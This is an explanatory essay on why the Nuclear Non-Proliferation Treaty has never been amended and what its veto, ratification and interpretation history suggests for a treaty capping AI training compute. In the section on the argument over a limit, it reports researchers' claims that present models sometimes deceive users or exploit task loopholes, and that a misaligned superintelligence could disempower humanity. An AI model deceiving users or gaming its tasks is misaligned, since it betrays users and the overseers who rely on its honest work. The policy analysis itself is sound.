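# Why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was never amended for new technology, and what that suggests for binding limits on AI training runs

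## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty does and what a limit on AI training would do

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The parties have never amended the NPT. As nuclear technology changed, governments adapted the rules by other means, mostly outside the treaty's text.

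Some researchers propose a binding international limit on the computation used to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI changes much faster than reactors and centrifuges, so anyone drafting such a limit has to decide early how its parties could revise it. The nuclear record is the longest available on that problem, though the two technologies differ in important ways.

### The exchange of promises

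The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has a preamble and eleven articles. It divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The other 186 parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. Because the date is written into the treaty, no other state can be added to these five under the present wording. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons.

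The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Article IV confirms that every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. In Article VI every party, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

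A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the option of building nuclear weapons on the day it joins and accepts inspections, while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and must negotiate on disarmament but have no deadline. Much of the later disagreement about the treaty comes from this uneven timing. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses half a year after their most recent review conference, a meeting held about every five years to assess how the treaty is working.

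Article III of the treaty gives the job of inspection to the IAEA, which was founded in 1957, before the treaty existed, and is not a party to it. The agency's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material are called safeguards. The IAEA compares the core of this work to auditing a bank. An inspector compares a facility's books with what the state has reported, then checks that the material is physically there. Inspectors also compare buildings with the designs the state submitted, and take swabs of dust, which can carry traces of undeclared material. A core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have voluntarily offered some or all of their civilian plants for inspection, and the agency applies safeguards at a selection of those.

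### Four ways to change what a treaty covers

Suppose a treaty restricts one kind of machine, and engineers then invent another that does the same job. The parties could amend the treaty to include the new machine, or agree that the existing wording already covers it. Those that are willing could sign an additional agreement about it. If the treaty has an annex listing restricted machines and an easy procedure for updating it, the parties could add the new machine to the list. Lawyers distinguish these routes because they differ in who must consent and who is bound.

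An amendment changes the text of a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines it as a formal alteration that affects all the parties and is made with the same formalities as the original treaty. In most cases those include ratification, the act by which a state accepts the new text as binding, usually after a vote at home. Many treaties set their own conditions for amendment. If a treaty sets none, the guide says that all parties must consent. The NPT's conditions are strict. An amendment needs the consent of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors.

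Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules, even a successful amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The old and new versions can then both remain in force. This is a problem for a weapons treaty because the state that stays with the old version may be the one the others were worried about.

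The parties to a treaty can agree on how to interpret it without changing its text. Under Article 31 of the same convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) annexes conclusions by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, on how far this can go. An agreed interpretation may narrow or widen the range of possible meanings, it need not be legally binding, and a conference of the parties can adopt one by consensus if the decision expresses real agreement on substance. In some circumstances a state's silence counts as acceptance. But the commission presumes that parties who do this mean to interpret their treaty, not amend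 it, and it notes that states have not generally recognised amendment by practice alone. So this method works only where the existing words can plausibly bear the new meaning.

A separate protocol is a further agreement alongside an existing one. The kind most relevant here is the optional protocol, which each state can choose whether to ratify. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, such protocols create a "two-tier system", with some parties under heavier duties than others. The nuclear example is the Additional Protocol, based on a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, which lets inspectors look for nuclear activity that a state has not declared. It supplements each state's safeguards agreement with the agency and does not change the NPT. By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional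 Protocol. (The NPT also has 191 parties, but a few states are on only one of the two lists.) Willing states could adopt the protocol without waiting for reluctant ones, but about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements remain under the older, weaker inspections.

Technical annexes are the fastest of the four routes where they exist. An annex is as binding as the rest of a treaty, according to the ITCILO, the training centre of the UN's labour agency, and drafters normally use it for technical details and long lists. A treaty can set a separate procedure for changing its annexes, which makes them useful for a changing technology. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add new families of chemicals to Schedule 1, one of the convention's lists, on proposals from Russia and a group of three Western states. The OPCW runs the convention, and its *Statement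 by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) reports that the change would bind all parties 180 days after formal notice, without any state having to ratify it. The process took about a year and a half from December 2018, when the secretariat finished evaluating the first proposal. The parties agreed by consensus, so this is weak evidence of how the procedure would work if a state objected.

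Other treaties have similar mechanisms. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can decide on adjustments that bind all of them. Under the clause in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, these take effect six months after notice unless the decision sets another date. For the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, an article-by-article commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website describes a formal amendment process for any part of the treaty and a "simplified" one for administrative or technical changes to certain parts of its protocol and annexes. The NPT has no technical annex.

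### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers write a program to set these weights. The program starts with more or less random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of some text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats these steps across a large share of the text that people have put online. The whole computation is called a training run, and a frontier run is one of the largest of its time.

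The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The same word turns up in the speed of hardware, in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. A run's total is speed multiplied by time:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

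A thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at half that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), would perform roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives totals of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The thousand chips would need around three months to match the DeepSeek-R1 total, and ten thousand would need about nine days. Total FLOP appeals to a regulator partly because it does not depend on how a developer spreads the work across chips and time.

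Counting operations has other advantages. A developer can estimate the total before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The operations also leave physical traces, since they take specialised chips, electricity and money. But the count does not measure danger. Scher and colleagues, who want a limit, say nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They add that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same number of FLOP more capable each year. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models over time, even if every party obeys it.

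Training also happens in stages. The long first stage, pre-training, uses huge amounts of general text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train that model further by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt problems in mathematics and programming and adjusting the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, made it by training a model they already had, DeepSeek-V3, to reason at length before answering. Post-training can add a good deal of capability with much less computation than pre-training, so a limit on single large runs could miss improvements made to an existing model in this way.

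### The argument over a limit

One of the most detailed proposals comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades.

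Scher and colleagues argue that because an automated process produces a model's weights, engineers cannot read its goals from them or set those goals by hand. Developers have not managed to stop present models from sometimes deceiving users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. A system far more capable than its makers, with goals they did not choose, might disempower or kill everyone. The case for a treaty rather than national laws rests on competition. Several heads of AI companies have spoken of catastrophic risk, yet each has reason to think that others will go ahead regardless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They add that someone could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful models.

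Opponents of a limit doubt the danger, the remedy, or both. The evidence on the danger is mostly expert opinion, and experts disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is a minority, but a remarkably large one for researchers assessing their own field. Surveys can't establish whether these judgments are right, because they concern something that has never happened.

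Even if the danger from advanced AI is real, a limit on training may not work. A nuclear bomb has almost no commercial use, while advanced AI promises enormous profits, so companies as well as governments would have a motive to evade a limit or lobby against it. Inspectors in a data centre might see military and commercial secrets that a reactor hall does not contain. Partial success may also not be enough. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, compared with the five that the NPT recognises, and many people consider that a fair result, but someone who believes that a single superintelligence could end humanity cannot accept a similar number of failures. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training is feasible to monitor because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They acknowledge many drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI capabilities and of the American lead,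 and they wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

Governments that accept the case for a limit on AI training would still have to write one that lasts. States have long disagreed about how easily treaties should change. In comments gathered by the United Nations in the early 1980s, the Netherlands expected states to accept treaties more and more on the condition that they could adapt them, and suggested a simplified procedure for certain parts. Another government wanted such procedures to remain an exception, used only for technical annexes. States can easily accept that compromise when the annex is a list of poisons that hardly any of them admits to wanting. In an AI agreement, the technical detail would be the FLOP figure, and whoever could change it would decide which companies and countries may build their next model. A treaty about a changing technology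 has to be adaptable, but states will join only if others cannot change it against their will, and it is unclear whether any design can satisfy both conditions.

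## Counting the votes and ratifications an NPT amendment needs

The drafters of the NPT cared more about protecting its members from unwanted changes than about keeping the treaty easy to update. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a petition, a vote and a round of ratifications. Any one of 34 states could currently block it at either the vote or ratification.

### From proposal to vote

Any party can propose an amendment by sending the text to the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, the depositary governments that keep the treaty's official papers. Under the wording published by UNODA, they "shall circulate it to all Parties to the Treaty", so they have no right to withhold a proposal they dislike, but the article sets no deadline for circulation.

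The proposal advances only if at least a third of the 191 parties, or 64 states, request a conference. The depositaries must then convene it and invite all the parties. No state has a veto at this stage. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, could call a conference without the support of any nuclear-weapon state.

Approval takes a majority of all the parties, which means 96 of 191, however many attend. A delegation that abstains or stays at home therefore has the same effect as one that votes no. (Governments disagree about whether North Korea is still a party, but it makes no difference here. With 190 parties the thresholds would still be 64 and 96.)

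### Who has a veto

Those 96 votes must include the votes of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and of every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the depositaries circulated the text. Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper's report on the September 2026 election to the Board, lists the 35 members for 2026–27. They include all five nuclear-weapon states. They also include India, which never joined the NPT and has no vote on amending it. That leaves 34 states with a veto: the five nuclear-weapon states and 29 others, from Angola to Togo.

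A proposer would need all 34 of those votes, plus any 62 of the other 157 parties. The amendment could pass with the remaining 95 opposed, but Honduras, which has a Board seat, could block it alone.

Getting 34 separate consents is hard even when no state is hostile. If each of the 34 states were 98% likely to agree and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.98^34, or about 50%. At 95% each, it would be about 17%. Governments influence one another, so the true odds could be better, but a state with no objection to the amendment might still withhold its vote to get something unrelated in return.

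The membership of this group depends on the date the amendment is circulated. Only states on the Board on that date can veto the text, and they keep their veto if they later leave. Eleven states joined the Board in September 2026, and later elections will replace some of the present members. A proposer could try to circulate an amendment in a year when a likely opponent was off the Board. Egypt, for example, is not on the 2026–27 list, so an amendment circulated during that term would not need its consent.

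This tactic would help only a little, because some states hardly ever leave the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based on the IAEA's archives, reports that the agency's members elect states to 22 of the present 35 seats and the outgoing Board designates states for the other 13. The designated seats go to the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. As early as 1969, American officials spoke of "11 de facto permanent members". An amendment that Canada or Japan disliked would probably face the same obstacle every year.

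The number of vetoes has also grown without any change to the NPT. The Board had 25 seats when governments began signing the treaty in 1968. It now has 35, and an amendment to the IAEA's founding document, its Statute, would raise the number to 43 if it ever took effect. Since nearly every state is in the NPT, nearly every new seat adds a veto. When IAEA members enlarge the Board to make it more representative, they also make the NPT harder to amend.

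### Whom an amendment would bind

An approved amendment binds no one until a majority of all the parties, including the same 34 states, has ratified it. Article VIII sets no deadline for ratification. The amendment then enters into force only for the states that have ratified it. A party that ratifies later is bound from that point.

If the parties amended the NPT to make the Additional Protocol, with its wider inspections, compulsory for every non-nuclear-weapon state, the amendment would enter into force once 96 parties had ratified it, including all 34 with a veto. The other 95 could lawfully continue under the old inspections. None of them would have had a seat on the Board when the text was circulated, but they could still include a state running a secret weapons programme.

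The NPT's drafters chose not to copy a stronger amendment rule from the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which three nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, had negotiated five years earlier, in 1963. The steps in that treaty, as read into the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1963), are almost the same as the NPT's: any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference. But only the three original parties have a veto. Once they and a majority of all the parties have ratified an amendment, it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

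The US and Soviet drafts of the NPT from August 1967 already extended the veto to members of the IAEA Board, but they kept the rule that an amendment in force binds all parties. The revised draft of January 1968 changed that rule so that an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

The most likely reason for both changes is that the treaty's inspections fall on the non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the 1963 rule, the nuclear powers and a majority made up of countries without a single reactor could have imposed new inspections on the civil nuclear industries of Japan or Canada. A veto for Board members protected these countries, because the Board's designated seats went to states with advanced nuclear technology. In 1963 the holders of those seats included Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Africa. The rule that an amendment binds only the states that ratify it protected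 everyone else. Governments did see a connection between the Board and the treaty. In 1970, when IAEA members were arguing about enlarging the Board, the Soviet delegation warned that upsetting its political balance might discourage states from joining the NPT, according to Mayhew.

A state that can refuse to be bound by an amendment still needs a veto if it relies on what other parties have promised. Japan, for instance, gave up nuclear weapons partly on the understanding that its neighbours would do the same and that other countries would sell it nuclear fuel and equipment. If those countries could amend their duties among themselves, Japan could refuse to ratify and still be worse off. With a veto, it can block the amendment. The nuclear-weapon states have a similar interest, since without a veto a majority could add a disarmament deadline to the treaty and then press them to accept it.

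### A procedure nobody seems to have used

There is no public record of any party formally proposing an amendment to the NPT. This is fairly good evidence that none has, because the depositaries would have had to send the text to every other party, and a document that went to some 190 foreign ministries would be hard to overlook. So far as anyone can tell, governments have never tested whether they could meet the conditions for amending the treaty.

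States have proposed many other ways to improve the treaty. *Major Proposals to Strengthen the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Harvey 2010) sorts the proposals in circulation before that year's review conference under thirteen headings, from verification and the fuel cycle to withdrawal from the treaty. On verification, the United States, the European Union and Japan wanted to make the Additional Protocol obligatory or universal. Other governments wanted assurance that voluntary measures would not become "legal safeguard obligations". An amendment could in principle have settled this, but states argued about it at the review conferences, which by custom work by consensus.

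At least one writer has explicitly defended leaving Article VIII unused. Charles Van Doren was a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which then handled such treaties for the American government. In *Avoiding Amendment of the NPT*, Van Doren (1995) accepted that the treaty was "neither perfect nor self-sufficient" but held that it did not need amending. He argued that the parties had already clarified, supplemented and enforced it by other means and could continue to do so, and that regular reviews would show them where it was falling short.

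The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties had to decide how long to extend it. Article X let them decide by a simple majority, with no vetoes and no ratifications. On 11 May they extended the treaty indefinitely. The drafters had thus chosen an easy procedure for extending the treaty but not for changing what it required.

Van Doren's position looks stronger when one compares an amendment with an optional protocol. Each binds only the states that ratify it, but a protocol can begin with a handful of willing states, while an NPT amendment has to wait for 96, including the 34. The Additional Protocol is in force for far more than 96 states. Yet the same obligations, proposed as an amendment in 2026, would need the consent of Argentina and Brazil, which both sit on the Board and have long declined to accept the protocol, so the amendment would very likely bind no one.

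Opening the text is also risky, because a conference that meets to consider one change gives other governments an occasion to demand their own. The NPT offers no example of this, but the IAEA does. When Canada formally proposed enlarging the IAEA's Board in 1997, as part of a compromise package, Mayhew found that Sudan, on behalf of the African states, and Morocco soon responded with their own amendments. In 1970 the Board could not choose among five rival texts and sent them all to the General Conference, the annual meeting of the agency's members. More is at stake in the NPT than Board seats. A party unhappy with the slow pace of disarmament could reasonably ask why Article VI should not be revised along with inspections.

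Some changes, however, are very hard to make without an amendment. Measures outside the treaty can add duties for states that want them, but they cannot recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state or remove a reluctant party's right to withdraw on three months' notice. Avoiding amendment also leaves obsolete provisions in place. Article V still promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use to dig canals and harbours but which no country now carries out.

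### The test-ban conference of January 1991

The closest thing to a trial of Article VIII took place under the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground, where the nuclear powers that joined it had moved their tests. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment to ban underground tests too. More than a third of the parties asked for a conference. The depositaries, the same three governments as for the NPT, therefore had to convene one, even though the United States and the United Kingdom opposed the proposal.

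Most governments favoured holding the meeting. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly (1989) voted 127 to 2, with 22 abstentions, for a resolution on the arrangements. It recommended a first session in June 1990 and a second from 7 to 18 January 1991, with the parties sharing the costs on the same scale as their UN contributions. The British government did not give the conference a high priority. A minister told the House of Lords that its delegation consisted of four people, two from its disarmament mission in Geneva and two from its UN mission in New York (Hansard, 1991).

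The conference never voted on the amendment itself. It adopted a much weaker decision by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, and the United States and the United Kingdom cast the two votes against. According to a written answer in Hansard (1991), the decision acknowledged that the issues were complex and asked the conference president to hold consultations, with a view to resuming work "at an appropriate time". Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg was later asked why Britain had opposed even consultations. He replied that the Conference on Disarmament was the best forum for the subject, according to the Commons record for November in Hansard (1991). That conference is a smaller negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, so the two countries could block an agreement there as well.

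The treaty had about 120 parties at the time, so 74 was a majority of all of them. If the same states had voted for the amendment itself, it would have met every condition for approval except the consent of two of the three original parties. Some of the 74 may have supported only further talks, so the vote is a rough guide to support for the amendment.

American policy changed soon afterwards. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing in 1992, and the Clinton administration backed a complete ban in 1993. In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a new treaty with its own system of monitoring stations and inspections, instead of amending the partial treaty, which still has its original wording. When India blocked consensus on the new treaty's final text in 1996, Australia and other supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes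 to 3, with 5 abstentions.

The vetoes may not have delayed a test ban by much, because any party could withdraw from the 1963 treaty at three months' notice. If a majority had been able to forbid underground testing over American objections, the United States could have left, and the world might have lost a treaty that was keeping radioactive fallout out of the air. With the veto, the argument continued inside the treaty. The procedure also let ordinary members force a debate that two powerful governments did not want. The proposal's sponsors knew from the beginning that both governments could veto it, and presumably thought that making them do so in public was worth the effort.

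The new treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was drafted, including India, Pakistan, North Korea and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any of the 44 can block the treaty, whereas only three states had a veto under the procedure that supporters of a complete ban had left behind. Even so, most states that once tested nuclear weapons have stopped.

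### How long ratification takes

Ratification could still take years after a proposal passed the vote. No NPT amendment has reached that stage, but amendments to other nuclear agreements have, under easier rules. Amendments to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which sets standards for guarding such material against theft, need ratification by two thirds of its parties. Amendments to the IAEA Statute need acceptance by two thirds of the agency's members. Neither procedure gives a single state a veto.

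| Amendment | Approved | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute: Board from 23 to 25 seats | 1961 | 1963 | under 2 years |
| IAEA Statute: larger Board | 1970 | 1973 | about 3 years |
| IAEA Statute: designated seat for China | 1984 | 1990 | about 6 years |
| IAEA Statute: Board from 35 to 43 seats | 1999 | not by September 2026 | 27 years so far |
| Physical protection convention: domestic material and facilities | 2005 | 2016 | nearly 11 years |

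The physical protection amendment had about as much support as any nuclear agreement is likely to get. The original convention mainly covered material in international transport. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists might steal uranium or plutonium from a laboratory, or sabotage a reactor. In July 2005 the parties agreed by consensus to extend the rules to material and facilities inside each country. The amendment entered into force in May 2016 and, like the NPT, binds only the states that have ratified it. On the same timetable, a limit on AI training runs that took effect in September 2026 would have been approved in November 2015, more than a year before researchers published the transformer, the design on which present language models are based.

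The amendments to the IAEA Statute show that states can adopt an amendment over a great power's opposition when no state has a veto. In 1970 the Soviet Union wanted a smaller Board than most other members did and backed a rival text. Mayhew recounts that the General Conference approved the larger version by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It was in force three years later. Under the NPT's rules, the Soviet Union could have blocked it alone.

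But removing the vetoes does not make states ratify. The General Conference approved the enlargement to 43 seats almost unanimously in October 1999, after 22 years of argument. By 2025 only 68 states had accepted it. The total required is two thirds of the membership, and since the IAEA keeps admitting new members, that figure rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an increase of about four every three years. Acceptances rose by eight between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. If both trends continue, the amendment will never enter into force. (A second amendment approved at the same session, which would let the agency budget for two years at a time, is also still short of the number it needs.)

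Few governments are campaigning against the 1999 amendment, and indifference explains much of the delay. Mayhew notes that the General Conference's resolutions urging members to accept it have hardly changed in wording since 2005, and sees this as a sign of fatigue. Parliamentary time is scarce, and a government gains little by being the sixty-ninth to accept an amendment that needs 120 acceptances.

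The amendment also has its own condition for taking effect. The Board must adopt, and the General Conference must confirm, a list assigning every IAEA member to one of eight regions, each by 90% of those voting. Regional membership is delicate because the regions determine who can stand for election, and Arab states did not want Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia. Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, proposed the 90% rule as a safeguard, and this made agreement on the amendment possible in 1999. The rule also allows the last states to object, or any others with more than a tenth of the votes, to keep the amendment out of force. No list has been adopted since. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said any such list would be too sensitive to touch, and others said there were several.

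Some members now argue that the amendment's distribution of seats no longer fits the agency's membership and that they should start again, while others don't want to reopen a bargain that took so long to reach. Ratification can be so slow that an amendment is out of date before it takes effect, as happened here, even though this one concerns committee seats and has little to do with technology.

The original ratifications of the NPT suggest how slowly some members might ratify an amendment. Van Doren gives the interval between signing and ratifying the treaty as 6 years for Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, 9 for Indonesia, 11 for Turkey and 13 for Egypt. The treaty met strong parliamentary opposition in Germany, Japan and Switzerland. These are some of the slowest cases, and they concern an entire treaty, in which a state gave up nuclear weapons for good,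 so a modest amendment might go through faster. But the NPT could enter into force in 1970 without any of these countries, because it needed only the three depositaries and forty other states. An amendment would have to wait for any of them that were on the Board when it was circulated. Belgium, Germany, Italy and Japan are all on the Board for 2026–27, and if one of them took six years to ratify an amendment circulated in that term, every other party would have to wait.

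## Deciding whether the existing words already cover a new technology

Clarifying the treaty is the easiest of the methods that Van Doren preferred to amendment, since no parliament needs to ratify an agreed interpretation. How far an interpretation can stretch depends on the treaty's wording, and the NPT's drafters left nearly all of its terms undefined.

### Words without definitions

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state by a cutoff date, but it defines almost nothing else. It does not define "nuclear weapon", "nuclear explosive device" or "manufacture". Weiss, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, treats these gaps as flaws. Governments have never agreed on what a nuclear explosion is, so the exact scope of the ban on explosive devices is unclear. It is just as unclear how much help to another country counts as assisting it to get a bomb.

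The best-known attempt to define "manufacture" came from William Foster, who led the American delegation in the negotiations. He told a US Senate committee that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would producing components that had no use except in a nuclear explosive. He said that enriching uranium under safeguards for a peaceful programme would not count. Historians of the negotiations generally accept Foster's account, but Weiss doubts that every party to the treaty would.

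The treaty also leaves out design. In 1975 Japan submitted a paper arguing that the treaty does not explicitly forbid weapons research that stops short of producing a device. Weiss mentions an experiment at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, which asked newly hired physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from published literature. The laboratory wanted to know whether outsiders could do it and had no plan to build the bomb, and any government could give the same reason for the same work.

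But the loose wording has also kept the treaty current. Weapons designers have changed their warheads a great deal since 1968, and no government has had to ask whether the new ones are nuclear weapons. A list of banned designs would have needed constant revision. Governments use lists to control nuclear exports, and the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) recommends that they review one of these lists "from time to time" to keep up with advances in technology.

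A careful definition can open a loophole. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in Latin America in 1967, defined them partly by their suitability for "warlike purposes". Argentina and Brazil argued that they could therefore develop nuclear explosives for engineering. The NPT, finished a year later, bans nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, but the test would clearly have violated the NPT if India had been a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

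### Peaceful nuclear explosions

This broad ban denied the non-nuclear-weapon states civilian nuclear explosives, which many of them expected to want. The United States carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973 to study civilian uses, such as freeing natural gas from rock, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 100, the last in 1988. In return, Article V obliged the nuclear-weapon states to share any benefits cheaply and without discrimination.

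Governments took the promise seriously at first. In the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (1975), the parties agreed that the price of the explosives should exclude research costs, and they urged the IAEA to start work on the international agreements that Article V called for. They noted that the technology was still at the stage of "development and study".

Article V's plan to provide peaceful nuclear explosions to other states never got much further, and the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones. A nuclear-weapon state that joined both treaties would then have promised to provide explosions that it had also agreed not to carry out. The NPT's parties dealt with this conflict at their 2000 review conference, where they affirmed by consensus that they would interpret Article V in light of the test ban.

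In practice this cancelled Article V without changing its text. The reading is a stretch but possible, because Article V concerns "potential benefits" from peaceful explosions, and if nobody carries out such explosions, there are no benefits to share. Agreement was also easier because hardly anyone still wanted the service. If a group of developing countries had been waiting to have canals dug cheaply with nuclear explosives, they would surely have blocked the consensus.

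The status of peaceful nuclear explosions is not quite settled, because the parties interpret the NPT in light of the test ban treaty, which is still not in force. China argued for an exception for such explosions until the last months of the test ban negotiations, and the final text allows a future review conference to reconsider them, though only by consensus.

### Fusion in the laboratory

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start it. In the 1960s American scientists began to study whether a laser could start fusion in a tiny pellet of fuel. The laser heats and crushes the pellet so fast that some of its nuclei fuse before it flies apart. This is a very small thermonuclear explosion. If it also counted as a "nuclear explosive device" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty banned laser fusion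 research in every non-nuclear-weapon state that ratified it, including Germany and Japan.

At the 1975 review conference, the United States stated that reactions started by lasers or particle beams in millimetre-sized pellets, and "nondestructively contained within a suitable vessel", are not nuclear explosive devices within the meaning of the NPT. No government objected. *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, quotes this unopposed statement and treats it as the basis for regarding such experiments as lawful.

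The legal basis for this reading is rather thin, because one government stated it and the others said nothing. Silence can count as acceptance, but only 58 parties took part in the 1975 conference, and China and France did not join the treaty until 1992. The reading has lasted because it is sensible and suits nearly everyone. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, the largest American fusion laser, released 3.15 megajoules from one pellet. That is about as much energy as three quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released some 20 million times more.

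The American statement has become dated because it is so specific. The delegation took a broad term and attached a short list of machines to it, covering lasers and beams. Physicists can also crush fusion fuel with a powerful pulse of electric current, which the list leaves out, and the National Research Council calls the status of such experiments under the NPT unclear.

The same argument returned with the test ban. *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Zerriffi, 2000) points out that this treaty does not define a nuclear explosion either. LCNP, an American lawyers' group that campaigns for disarmament, argues that the plain wording of the ban covers experiments meant to ignite a pellet, and adds that the California laser belongs to a nuclear weapons programme. Those who disagree reply that a tiny contained reaction is nothing like the test of a warhead,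 and cite the 1975 statement. The Clinton administration decided that the experiments were allowed, and the Obama administration kept to that view. But the 1975 statement supports that view less than those who cite it suggest, because it was about devices and the test ban prohibits explosions.

Deciding whether a fusion power station is a "nuclear explosive device" would not solve the proliferation problems it raises. Its neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, and it would make its own tritium, a form of hydrogen used to increase the power of nuclear bombs. The National Research Council estimates that a plant producing one gigawatt of heat would breed about 60 kilograms of tritium a year. It says a diversion of a few grams would be hard to detect and would matter in a country that already had nuclear weapons. Inspectors under the NPT mainly account for uranium, plutonium and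 thorium. A pure fusion plant need not contain any of these, and inspectors would then have no routine work there. The council suggests that such plants in non-nuclear-weapon states may have to come under IAEA safeguards.

### Neptunium and americium

Spent reactor fuel contains small amounts of neptunium and americium, two metals that could in principle fuel a bomb. By the late 1990s, some specialists worried about plants that separate useful materials from spent fuel. WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* reports the physicist David Albright's concern that a non-nuclear-weapon state could build up an uninspected stock of either metal while keeping all its promises to the IAEA.

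NPT safeguards apply to "source or special fissionable material", and the IAEA's Statute lists the materials in each category. Neptunium and americium are in neither, but the Statute lets the Board of Governors add materials. This looks like a way round the NPT's amendment procedure, since a majority of the Board could extend inspections to more materials without facing any of the 34 vetoes.

When the IAEA's Board adds a material, the addition takes effect for a state with an existing safeguards agreement "only upon acceptance by the State". This clause is in the model for safeguards agreements between the IAEA and NPT members, and the IAEA reproduces it in its safeguards glossary. At the end of 1999, 128 states had NPT safeguards agreements in force. If the Board had added neptunium, each could have decided whether to accept the addition.

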